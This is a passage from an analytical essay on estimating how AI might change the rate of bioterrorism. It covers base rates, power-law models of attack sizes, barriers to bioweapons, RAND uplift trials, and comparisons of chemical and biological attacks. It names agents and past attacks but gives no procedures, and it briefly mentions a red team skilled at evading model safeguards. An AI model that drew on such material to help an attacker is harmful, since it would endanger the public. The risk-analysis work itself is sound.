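The quiet record is thus more probable under the lower rate, but only by a factor of 1.8. A person who considered the two rates equally plausible beforehand should now put 65 percent on the lower and 35 percent on the higher, which is hardly a verdict. For the evidence to favour 0.3 percent by twenty to one, the quiet would have to last about 250 years:

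T = ln(20) / (0.015 − 0.003) ≈ 250

Fifty years without a mass-casualty attack is good evidence that such attacks were not happening every couple of decades. A quiet period that long is about 17 times as likely at an annual rate of 0.3 percent as at 6 percent. The record barely helps to distinguish between low rates, because 50 quiet years are likely whether attacks happen once in 300 years or once in 3,000.

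A single event would be stronger evidence about the rate than all the quiet years have been. If one had occurred in those 50 years, the evidence would favour 1.5 percent over 0.3 percent by 2.7 to one. For forecasts of human-caused epidemics, COVID-19 may have been such an event. Someone who is sure that it came from a laboratory should treat the 50 years as evidence for the higher of these two rates, while someone who is sure that it did not should treat them as evidence for the lower.

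The 1.5 percent figure is a conditional forecast, meaning that it assumes certain AI capabilities have arrived. Attackers did not have those capabilities during the 50 years, so even overwhelming evidence that the rate was 0.3 percent in that period would not show that the forecast is wrong.

### From small attacks to large ones

Small terrorist attacks are common enough to study, and their death tolls follow a regular pattern. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, used this pattern to assess how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 had been. The Department of Defense had asked the group whether anyone could anticipate catastrophic terrorism, including attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

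JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) used a power law, a curve on which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes attacks rarer by the same factor. For the terrorist attacks in its data, that factor was about 24. If 1,000 attacks killed at least ten people each, one would expect about 42 of them to kill at least 100 and one or two to kill at least 1,000. Power laws are "heavy-tailed", meaning that very large events are much more common than under a bell curve, such as the one that describes human height.

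On JASON's curve, a deadly attack has a 0.00282 percent chance of killing at least 2,749 people, the toll in New York on 11 September. Multiplying that chance by the 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and mid-2006 gives 0.257 expected attacks of that size. By the Poisson formula, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.257), or 23 percent, so a model could have allowed for the attack. Using the same method and assuming a steady number of attacks, JASON put the chance of another in the following decade at about 7 percent.

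Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found that a single curve fitted to attacks of every size predicts that 4 percent of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when 7.5 percent did. After they corrected JASON's inputs, this simple method gave an estimate of 18 percent. Fitting the curve only to attacks with at least ten deaths raised the estimate to 32 percent. Including small attacks had distorted the estimate for large ones even within conventional terrorism, where there were thousands of cases.

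Their main analysis covered 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the New York attack before fitting, so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability, and refitted the curves to thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much the estimate varied. The power law put the probability at 30 to 35 percent, depending on how they chose the cutoff for large attacks, while two curves that eventually fall faster put it at 19 and 11 percent. All of the curves fit the observed attacks about equally well, so the data could not be used to tell which was correct. Their estimates differ most for attacks larger than any in the data, which are the most relevant to forecasts of catastrophe.

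The forecasts also depended heavily on the assumed number of attacks. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September at 4 to 12 percent if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and at 19 to 46 percent if there were 2,000. They assumed that the process producing attacks would stay the same, but warned that this was unlikely to hold in the long term. Paddock (2013) notes in *Editorial*, the introduction to the published discussion of their work, that other statisticians questioned whether attacks are independent and follow a single distribution.

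### Applying the curve to biological weapons

Clauset and Woodard also broke their estimate down by weapon. For chemical and biological weapons together, the chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths was 2.3 percent over the 40 years, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 8.5 percent. For explosives it was 37 percent. Chemical and biological attacks had a heavier tail, but they were so rare at every size that an attack this deadly was still less likely than one with explosives.

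Spread over 40 years, 2.3 percent is about 0.06 percent a year, roughly a thirtieth of the 1.9 percent that Laplace's rule gives after 50 years without an event. The two differ because Laplace's rule ignores the information about small attacks. The lower estimate is uncertain, since it rests on a handful of mostly chemical cases, but the gap shows how much of the 1.9 percent comes from the prior.

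*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a similar method to reach a much higher figure. It assumes one attack a year and takes a power law for chemical and biological terrorism from earlier research. Under that law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack only about three times rarer. The paper estimates the risk of human extinction, but the same curve implies a 3.2 percent yearly chance of an attack with at least 1,000 deaths and a 0.3 percent chance of one with at least 100,000.

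The curve predicts far more deadly attacks than the record shows. At one attack a year, about 16 attacks in 50 years should have killed ten people or more, but the 33 biological attacks that Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone found killed nine people in total. The starting rate is too high because the curve describes attacks that kill at least one person, and the terrorist incidents behind the figure of one a year include only one such attack in about four decades. Starting from that rate would cut the estimates roughly fortyfold, to less than 0.01 percent a year for 100,000 deaths. The article describes its extrapolation as naive but conservative, because historical data leave out technological change. The estimate may be conservative for the future, but it is far too high as a description of the past.

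Even a curve that fitted every past attack might not describe epidemics. The toll from a bomb or a non-contagious agent depends on the size of the attack, but the toll from a contagious agent depends mainly on how many others each infected person infects. If an attack infects ten people and each case leads to an average of 0.8 more, the outbreak dies out after about 50 cases. If each case leads to an average of two more, the same attack causes more than 10,000 cases in the tenth round of infection alone, unless people change their behaviour or health authorities step in.

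If terrorists released an agent that spreads widely from person to person, the sizes of the resulting outbreaks might not follow a smooth curve. Many could die out early and a few become enormous, with little in between. The small outbreaks would then be a poor guide to how often the enormous ones occur. There are also no small ones to fit a curve to, because no recorded terrorist attack released such an agent.

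JASON warned that a curve fitted to past attacks gives no insight into attacks that tend to be very large but are too rare to have happened yet, and gave nuclear terrorism as an example. In its chapter on bioterrorism, it asked how anyone could know that a large attack would come from the same distribution as the small ones, and whether there were enough small ones to estimate a distribution. To fill the gap, it suggested collecting data on hoaxes, statements of intent and attempts to acquire restricted materials, and checking whether they correlate with real attacks. Acquisition attempts seem promising for this purpose, but hoaxes seem much less so because one man with flour and yeast can apparently produce hundreds of them.

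A curve based on bombings may understate the danger, because an epidemic, unlike a bomb, can go on killing people in other cities for months. It may also overstate the danger, because thousands of people have built bombs, but no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. Which error is larger depends on why so few people have come close to a working biological weapon, and that can't be learned from death tolls.

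## Why have biological attacks been so rare?

Researchers offer four main explanations for the small number of biological attacks. The weapons may be hard to make, few people may want to kill strangers indiscriminately, those who do may prefer easier weapons, and the police may stop many of the rest. Any of these could keep the count low, and they combine roughly as a product:

successful attacks = people who want mass casualties × share who choose biology × share who avoid arrest × share who succeed technically

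AI most directly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. It could therefore cause a large increase in attacks if they are rare because nearly everyone who tries fails, but only a small increase if they are rare because few people try.

### Technical difficulty

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's extracts from the 2014 book that followed, gives her account of how little the large programmes achieved for the money they spent. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over 60 years, but its work on engineered pathogens never went beyond exploration. Iraq's programme ran for 20 years and produced bombs that would have destroyed most of the agent inside them. The Aum Shinrikyo cult spent about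 $10 million over six years and failed at every stage.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes these failures largely to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to convey in writing. Her main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is an anthrax weapon that a Soviet institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory had detailed protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years.

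This is good evidence that written instructions were not enough even for trained people with state support. Its implications for a lone attacker are less clear. The Soviet factory had to make a military weapon in quantity, and much of the trouble in the book's cases came from scaling up production. Someone trying to start an epidemic with a contagious agent would not need to produce large quantities.

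Practitioners who have never worked on weapons also stress hands-on skill. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and sorted their explanations for the rarity of attacks into nine factors. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from somebody who already does it. A novice's work would often fail, and the novice might not find out why for weeks, if ever. One reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerates, because introductory chemistry courses teach some of what it presents as expert judgment. The reader also argued that Aum's incompetence was too unusual to be a guide to other groups.

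The barrier may also be weakening. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, concluded that changes in science and technology, particularly in communications, had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Language models may have eroded it further. In 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggested in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them.

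Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a novice cannot tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone manual skill. A laboratory trial in which a language model did not significantly help novices gives this some support. But even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make the skills easier to transfer. Few people, then, seem to think the barrier is permanent.

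### RAND's test of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early RAND experiment on AI and these barriers, in which twelve teams of three played attackers and wrote plans. Each team received one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Each participant had seven weeks and could work at most 80 hours.

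Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which penalises plans that are strong on one measure and very weak on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37, whereas the ordinary average of the two would have been 2.88.

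Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans from teams with a language model scored 3.30. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no plan was rated satisfactory. But the study compared only four teams with eight, so it could have missed a real effect. The published scores imply a 95 percent interval for the effect of having a model, from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

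Differences between the teams seemed to matter more than access to a model. Three extra teams brought the number of participants to 45. Two of these teams had little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored highest, but its plan skipped the scoring discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Its success in biology seemed to come from careful reading of academic papers, not from the model. One of the two models also refused many questions, so the experiment partly measured how well that model's safeguards worked.

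Mouton and colleagues suggested that planning a biological attack may be very hard, and noted that this fits the historical record. But the record fits just as well if hardly anybody wants to carry one out, so it can't confirm that difficulty is the reason attacks have been rare.

The finding of no significant uplift in planning is now mainly of historical interest. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed it alongside an OpenAI study with 100 participants, which also found no statistically significant uplift. But according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance 2.53-fold in trials on acquiring biological weapons. By July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* had reported that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly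 stronger acquisition plans with a frontier model. These trials overturn the finding about planning, but they don't show that people who write better plans could do the laboratory work.

### The Norwegian bomber

Other RAND analysts, Brent and McKelvey (2025), argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments wrongly assume that biological weapons require tacit knowledge, or hands-on laboratory skill. They break technical projects down into "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that language models can describe these in words. As a test case for other viruses, they asked three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, quotes them and RAND's president,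 Jason Matheny, as saying that the remaining barriers "are falling apart".

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned the chemistry from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the argument, says his notes show that he repeatedly solved problems that written instructions had not covered. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

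The case shows that a determined amateur can acquire practical skill without a teacher, which makes a lack of formal training less reliable as a safeguard. But errors may matter less in chemistry than in biology, even when the chemical procedure has more steps. Olvera points out that a contaminant at one part per million is usually negligible in chemistry, while a single stray bacterium can multiply and ruin a culture within hours. Someone can therefore follow a simple biological procedure and still fail repeatedly.

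We also can't estimate an amateur's chances of success from Breivik's case. He is well known because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. The poliovirus dialogues leave a similar gap, since they tested whether the advice was right but didn't measure how often a beginner could carry it out.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey use "tacit" for knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, so it stops being tacit once somebody explains it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such definitions are too narrow. She argues that some skills are unconscious and that some knowledge belongs to a team without any member having all of it. Breivik's success is weak evidence about making a pathogen if that work depends on such knowledge, but if a patient person can manage without it, the Soviet factory is the misleading example. Neither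 side has data on how often capable amateurs fail at biological work and why, which would settle the question.

### Scarce intent

Breivik also shows that a patient and technically able extremist may never choose biological weapons. Nearly everyone with the relevant training seems not to choose them either. The United States produces almost 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, as Transformer notes, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

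A doctorate in biology does not mean someone can build a weapon, and experts disagree widely about how many people could. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports two estimates of how many Americans could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students, and estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 of them had the skills and equipment and could work out the method from publications. Michael Montague, a biosecurity expert, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including those in industry, and ended with 40 to 70. He assumed that only one in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough.

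If nobody capable of a biological attack has carried one out, that is strong evidence of restraint only if many people were capable. Suppose 10,000 people had the ability throughout the past ten years and none attacked. That is 100,000 person-years, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003 percent a year for the chance that any one of them attacks. With only 50 capable people, there are 500 person-years and the limit is 0.6 percent. If AI gave the ability to another 100,000 people with similar motives, there could be up to three attacks a year under the first limit and up to 600 under the second. Both figures are upper limits, so the actual number could be lower.

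People who become capable of a biological attack through AI might also have different motives from scientists, so scientists' restraint is poor evidence of how they would behave. Biologists who carried out an attack would lose careers they spent years training for, and Transformer observes that people with a motive for mass murder rarely have deep biological expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could give that expertise to people who are malicious but otherwise average.

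Few organised terrorists appear to want to start an epidemic, either. An assessment in CTC Sentinel (2022) concluded that COVID-19 was more likely to discourage most terrorist groups from using biological weapons than to encourage them, with exceptions for apocalyptic cults and some environmental, far-right and Islamist extremists. These exceptions matter because a single group might be enough to start an epidemic with a contagious agent.

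### Easier weapons

Olvera's interviewees also think biological weapons are bad weapons for most purposes. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can't vaccinate supporters without risking discovery. Bombs and guns are cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI also makes some other kinds of attack easier, so Olvera argues that it does little yet to change which weapon an attacker would choose.

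In 12 plots in the Maryland data, the plotters abandoned biological weapons for conventional ones. They may have decided that biological weapons would not serve their aims, but they may also have switched because a bomb was all they could make. If AI made biological weapons easier to make, people who had rejected them as too difficult might return to them, but those who thought they would not serve their aims would still have no reason to.

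The argument that biological attacks are rare because pathogens make bad weapons is also strongest for attackers with limited aims. A group that wants to take territory or win supporters has good reason to avoid an epidemic, but the lack of control would be much less of a drawback for a group like R.I.S.E., which hoped to kill most of humanity.

### Policing

Police can prevent attacks without arresting anyone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the threat alone of an inspection or police activity could lead the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo programmes to stop work, move equipment or destroy material. Such interruptions are especially damaging when the material is alive. Secrecy also slows learning, because people who are hiding cannot freely ask for help or compare results. Arrest figures therefore understate what policing achieves, and some apparent technical difficulties may be caused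 by the need to hide.

The police did not stop Aum's biological programme during the years when it was trying to spread agents. Insiders are even harder to catch, because they have legitimate reasons to handle dangerous material. The FBI's case against Bruce Ivins is an example. Audrey Kurth Cronin argues in CTC Sentinel that the most significant new risks come largely from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives. Sharkey and Montague disagreed about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night.

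AI could weaken this protection if a plotter can get advice from a model instead of a person who might inform on him. AI could also strengthen the protection if AI companies detect dangerous requests and report them.

### If AI makes technical work easier

RAND's most recent work, an August 2026 roadmap, treats the danger as serious but still manageable. It recommends nine measures to restrict access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. Lead author Steph Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that AI's biological capabilities were advancing very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If she is right, the record up to that point contains little evidence about what would happen after those thresholds were crossed.

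The four explanations make different predictions about that:

| Main reason attacks are rare | Prediction if technical work becomes easier |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Successful attacks rise, possibly many times over, and the old rate becomes a poor guide |
| Scarce intent | Attacks rise only as far as the newly capable include people who want mass casualties |
| Easier weapons | Little changes unless biology becomes more attractive compared with bombs and guns |
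| Policing | Attempts and arrests both rise, and successes rise mainly if AI also makes plots quicker or harder to detect |

Even if attacks have been rare because they are technically difficult, AI could increase the number of capable people by very different amounts. Sharkey assumed that only about a third of the people with suitable skills and equipment could work out the method without help. If AI gave them all that knowledge, his number of capable academics would roughly triple, to between 20,000 and 30,000. Montague assumed that only a tenth knew how to carry out one crucial step. If everyone knew how, his number would rise tenfold, but only to between 400 and 700, because most people would still lack equipment or privacy.

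Both calculations concern people who already work in biology, and a lack of motive is probably a large part of why they so rarely carry out attacks. Lack of skill probably matters more among people with no training, some of whom certainly want to kill. An AI system that makes trained biologists somewhat more productive could therefore barely change the number of attacks, while one that lets an untrained person carry out every step could increase it sharply.

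## What does the greater frequency of chemical attacks show?

Terrorists have carried out about eleven chemical attacks for every biological one. Two of the usual explanations for the rarity of biological attacks, that few people want to commit them and that policing prevents them, should apply to chemical attacks too. If some people want to poison strangers but mostly use chemicals, an obstacle specific to biological weapons may be keeping them from using those. If that obstacle is technical difficulty, AI could reduce it.

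### Counts from the same database

A fair ratio of chemical to biological attacks requires counting both in the same database, over the same years and under the same rules. In *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, Tin, Granholm and colleagues (2021) searched the Global Terrorism Database for both kinds of attack and excluded ambiguous events. Binder gives the share of each kind in the Maryland CBRN database, which also includes plots that never became attacks.

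| | Chemical | Biological | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2018 | 347 | 31 | 11 to 1 |
| Deaths in those attacks | 921 | 9 | 102 to 1 |
| Injuries in those attacks | 13,361 | 806 | 17 to 1 |
| Events including plots, Maryland, 1990–2024 | about 456 | about 132 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Attacks or attempted attacks, Maryland, 1990–2024 | about 237 | 28 | 8.5 to 1 |

The ratio for deaths is misleading, because other weapons killed many of the people who died in chemical attacks. In the Maryland data up to 2020, Tin, Cheng and colleagues counted 965 deaths in chemical events. Binder's count runs four years longer, but he included only people known to have died from the chemical agents and found 546. He could not determine the number for 28 attacks, so the true figure is probably higher, but explosives presumably account for much of the difference between the two counts.

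The Global Terrorism Database shows a similar drop. *Chemical Agent Use in Terrorist Events* (Tin and Ciottone, 2022) counted only attacks in which a chemical was the primary weapon, and found 292 attacks with 284 deaths through 2019. On that count, the ratio of chemical to biological deaths is about 32 to 1.

### Industrial chemicals and manufactured agents

Most chemical attackers did not make their weapon. Of the 292 attacks Tin and Ciottone counted, 52 involved acid, 27 tear gas, 24 chlorine and nine pepper spray or mace. Only 13 involved a nerve agent or mustard agent, which somebody has to manufacture for use as a weapon.

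A search of the same database for the same years found 33 biological attacks, more than twice as many as the 13 chemical attacks with nerve or mustard agents. Chemical attacks are therefore more frequent only because they include attacks with cruder substances, most of which the attackers could buy or steal. Throwing acid, for example, poses no technical problem, so the eleven-to-one ratio of chemical to biological attacks is largely a comparison between buying a weapon and making one.

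The attack counts do not show that biological weapons are easier to make than nerve agents. Tin, Granholm and colleagues counted 31 biological attacks, of which 20 involved anthrax or suspected anthrax. Many of those 20 were probably the letters an insider sent in 2001. Another of the 31 attacks involved faecal matter, a weapon little more sophisticated than acid.

### The argument for a barrier specific to biology

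The argument from the ratio has four steps:

1. Some groups were willing to use unconventional weapons, as the 593 events in the Maryland database show.
2. At least some of them considered biology. In 51 events, the plotters explored both chemical and biological agents.
3. They chose chemicals more often, and the chemical plots got further. About 52 percent of chemical events reached an attack or attempted attack, compared with 21 percent of biological ones.
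4. Something specific to biology therefore put them off or defeated them.

Chemical attacks outnumber biological ones by 8.5 to 1 because there are 3.4 times as many chemical events, and those events are about 2.5 times as likely to reach an attack. The plotters' choice of weapon therefore explains more of the gap than their progress towards an attack, though some may have chosen chemicals because they expected biology to be hard.

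The difference in completion rates is better evidence of difficulty, since everyone in the biological group had at least considered biology. But it probably overstates the difficulty. An acid attack takes so little preparation that there is little opportunity for the plotter to fail or the police to intervene, and an abandoned acid plot is unlikely to be recorded in a database. A plot to make a biological agent can take months and leave evidence even if it never produces one.

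### Aum Shinrikyo's turn to sarin

A better comparison would follow one group that tried both kinds of weapon with the same money and aims. Aum Shinrikyo comes closest. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult pursued chemical weapons alongside its biological programme and eventually as a substitute for it. The biological releases harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The cult's two attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed 20 people, 13 of them on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

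Former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig led a team that interviewed members of the cult, some of them on death row. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his explanation that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. Bleek writes that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, thought American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked.

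Aum's experience is strong evidence against the idea that terrorists avoid biology only because it doesn't suit their aims. The cult wanted to hasten the apocalypse and returned to biological weapons after repeated failures. Its experience is weaker evidence about how hard biology is for a competent group. The cult's lead biologist had trained in virology but was trying to work with bacteria, whereas Tin, Cheng and colleagues note that the chemist behind the subway attack had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Part of the difference in results may come from the chemist's training being better suited to the work. Bleek attributes the biological program's failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task.

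Still, he thinks several of the cult's problems would each have been enough to cause the failure. If the cult had solved one, another would probably have stopped it. A better adviser might have helped with any one of these problems, but would have had to help with nearly all of them to change the outcome.

### Chlorine and mustard in Iraq and Syria

Al-Qaeda in Iraq had no similar trouble producing its chemical, because chlorine was already used to treat water. It carried out about 20 attacks with chlorine bombs between October 2006 and June 2007. One of them exposed as many as 300 civilians, but the chlorine seems to have killed almost nobody. Peter Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel that Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network, told him people were dying from the blast and not the gas. Columb Strack's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*,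 in the same journal, also concludes that the chlorine did not make the bombs deadlier.

The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, also began with chlorine and then made its own mustard agent. Before that, Aum was the only non-state group that had produced a chemical warfare agent in useful quantities. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the international chemical weapons watchdog had confirmed the use of mustard in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015.

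Estimates of the group's chemical attacks differ by a factor of two. Strack counts at least 76 over three years, based on news and social media reports, many of them unverified. Binder and two colleagues, also in CTC Sentinel, count possibly 37, with a handful of confirmed deaths. They found reasonable support for one death and 39 injuries from mustard agent alone.

Strack attributes the Islamic State's chemical programme to secure territory, laboratory equipment in Mosul and easy access to materials, advantages that no lone attacker would have. Even so, the group's mustard agent was low-grade, and the recorded attacks stopped when it lost Mosul in 2017. By then it had begun dropping explosives from commercial drones, which disrupted enemy troops in much the same way as the chemical attacks and were cheaper and easier to use.

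The results may have disappointed the group's leaders. Binder and his colleagues searched more than 80 issues of the group's publications and found no mention of chemical weapons in those published around the time of 16 chemical incidents, although the group advertised even minor operations. They could not establish why. Disappointment would explain the silence, but so would a fear among the leaders that supporters would be appalled.

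### Other explanations for the ratio

The chlorine attacks may have happened because chlorine was available in bulk, which has little to do with how hard biology is. Nothing comparable was available to someone who wanted to start an epidemic. The bombings stopped when Iraq apparently restricted chlorine shipments in 2007, though arrests and an increase in American troops may also have been responsible.

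Chemicals also suit a battlefield better. They act at once, an attacker can aim them at a position, and they do not infect his own side. The Islamic State used them largely to slow advancing troops, and a disease that takes days to appear would be useless for that. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in the Maryland database (43 percent) took place during an active insurgency. If all 122 were chemical, leaving them out would reduce the number of chemical attacks per biological attack from 8.5 to about 4.

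Binder and his colleagues think local history also helps explain why the Islamic State took an interest in chemical weapons and why it did not use them outside Iraq and Syria. Iraq had made and used such weapons under Saddam Hussein, and the Syrian government was using them during the civil war.

A few groups therefore strongly influence the ratio. Binder traces the three main surges in attacks to Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found that chemical incidents peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021. Chemical weapons did not become harder to make over those five years, so the number of attacks evidently depends heavily on whether a group like the Islamic State exists and holds territory.

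Finally, Aum's sarin attack on the subway was impossible to miss, but its biological releases went unrecognised at the time. If investigators never recognised other failed biological attacks, the true ratio of chemical to biological attacks is lower than the recorded one.

These explanations don't rule out a technical barrier, and Aum's record is hard to explain without one. But they may account for part of the elevenfold difference, so the full difference is not a reliable measure of how much harder biological attacks are than chemical ones.

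### Why easier weapons still killed few people

The 347 chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database killed 921 people in total, so no single attack killed 1,000. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.9 percent on the chance that a chemical attack kills that many. For the 31 biological attacks, the same rule gives a limit of nearly 10 percent, because there have been so few. The chemical record is thus much better evidence than the biological record that an attacker who has a weapon will usually fail to cause mass casualties with it.

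Al-Qaeda in Iraq had chlorine but could not use it to much effect. The Islamic State could manufacture a chemical agent but still killed far more people with conventional weapons. Bergen makes a similar comparison for the United States, where a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

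Removing one barrier can greatly increase the relative risk of a successful attack even if the absolute risk stays low. Suppose an attack must pass three stages and has a 10 percent chance at each, so that it succeeds one time in 1,000. If AI made the first stage certain, it would succeed one time in 100. Ten times as many attacks would succeed, although 99 percent of attempts would still fail. The increase would be tenfold however difficult the remaining stages were.

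Righetti builds his estimates for epidemics this way. In his scenario with AI help, the share of people with science degrees who could make a virus rises from about 1 percent to 11 percent. The share who would be caught or stopped stays at about a third, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic stays at about 20 percent.

Chemical weapons are least useful as a guide to that last stage, because it has no chemical equivalent. With a contagious agent, an attack as weak as those in Iraq might be enough.

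### The effect of better technical help

The Maryland figures allow a rough estimate of how technical help might affect the number of biological attacks. If help had let biological plots reach an attack as often as chemical ones did, the 132 biological events would have produced about 69 attacks instead of 28 (two a year instead of 0.8), or about 2.5 times as many. If help had also led plotters to choose biology as often as chemistry, there would have been about 237 attacks, or 8.5 times as many.

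Both figures rest on the assumption that technical difficulty explains the whole difference, which overstates its role given the other explanations. But AI's effect could still be larger than either figure. The figures cover only people who plotted some kind of attack, so they leave out anyone who never started because the task looked hopeless. An AI system could also help with stages at which chemical attackers failed.

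The history of chemical terrorism gives some reason to doubt that attackers would use better information to make more advanced weapons. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* (DeLuca, Chai and colleagues, 2020) compares attacks before and after 11 September 2001. Among those that fitted a traditional category of chemical weapon, the share involving nerve agents fell from 9.3 to 1.2 percent, which implies a drop from four attacks to one. The share involving choking agents, mainly chlorine, rose from 7 to 48.1 percent, or from about three attacks to 39. Technical information became much easier to find over those decades, yet attackers mostly moved towards choking agents, which are cruder than nerve agents.

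They could do so because a cruder chemical weapon was available. The nearest equivalent in biology is ricin, which accounts for 51 of the 123 biological events that Tin, Cheng and colleagues counted. An extremist who wants only to frighten or poison a few people may therefore keep choosing ricin or chlorine, no matter how good the technical help becomes. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has no such substitute. Hardly any of the recorded attacks had that aim, so the ratio of chemical to biological attacks is almost no guide to what such a person would do with better help.

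## How did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament use the record?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its questions concerned biological attacks larger than any that terrorists have carried out. Most participants started from a base rate of zero for these questions, yet both experts and generalists ended up expecting at least one non-state attack to kill more than 1,000 people by 2050.

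### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The superforecasters were generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biology or existential risk in general. Williams classifies 14 of them as biorisk experts, and the expert figures below come from those 14 unless stated otherwise.

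Economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. The teams also wrote up the best argument for their median forecast, and arguments for higher and lower numbers.

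The organisers set aside money to reward accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030. A small prize payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so on the long-run questions about existential risk they also rewarded participants for predicting other experts' and superforecasters' answers. Karger and his colleagues had already tested this method on members of the public, using short-run questions. People paid for guessing superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive.

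Fourteen questions dealt with biology. The organisers kept the most extreme outcomes out of the debate because they feared that written arguments about them might spread dangerous ideas. In surveys before and after the tournament, they asked whether a pathogen would kill at least 10 percent of humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, but did not ask for reasons.

### Starting from zero

The teams first had to decide whether the record should include attempts and suspected uses as well as confirmed uses. Aum Shinrikyo's biological releases, for example, count only if the record includes more than confirmed uses. The teams also disagreed about how far back to look.

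Most participants chose to count past events that would have met the criteria of the question they were forecasting. They therefore counted no non-state attacks at either the 1,000-death or the 100,000-death threshold, and at least one state attack at the 1,000-death threshold, because of Japan's attacks on China.

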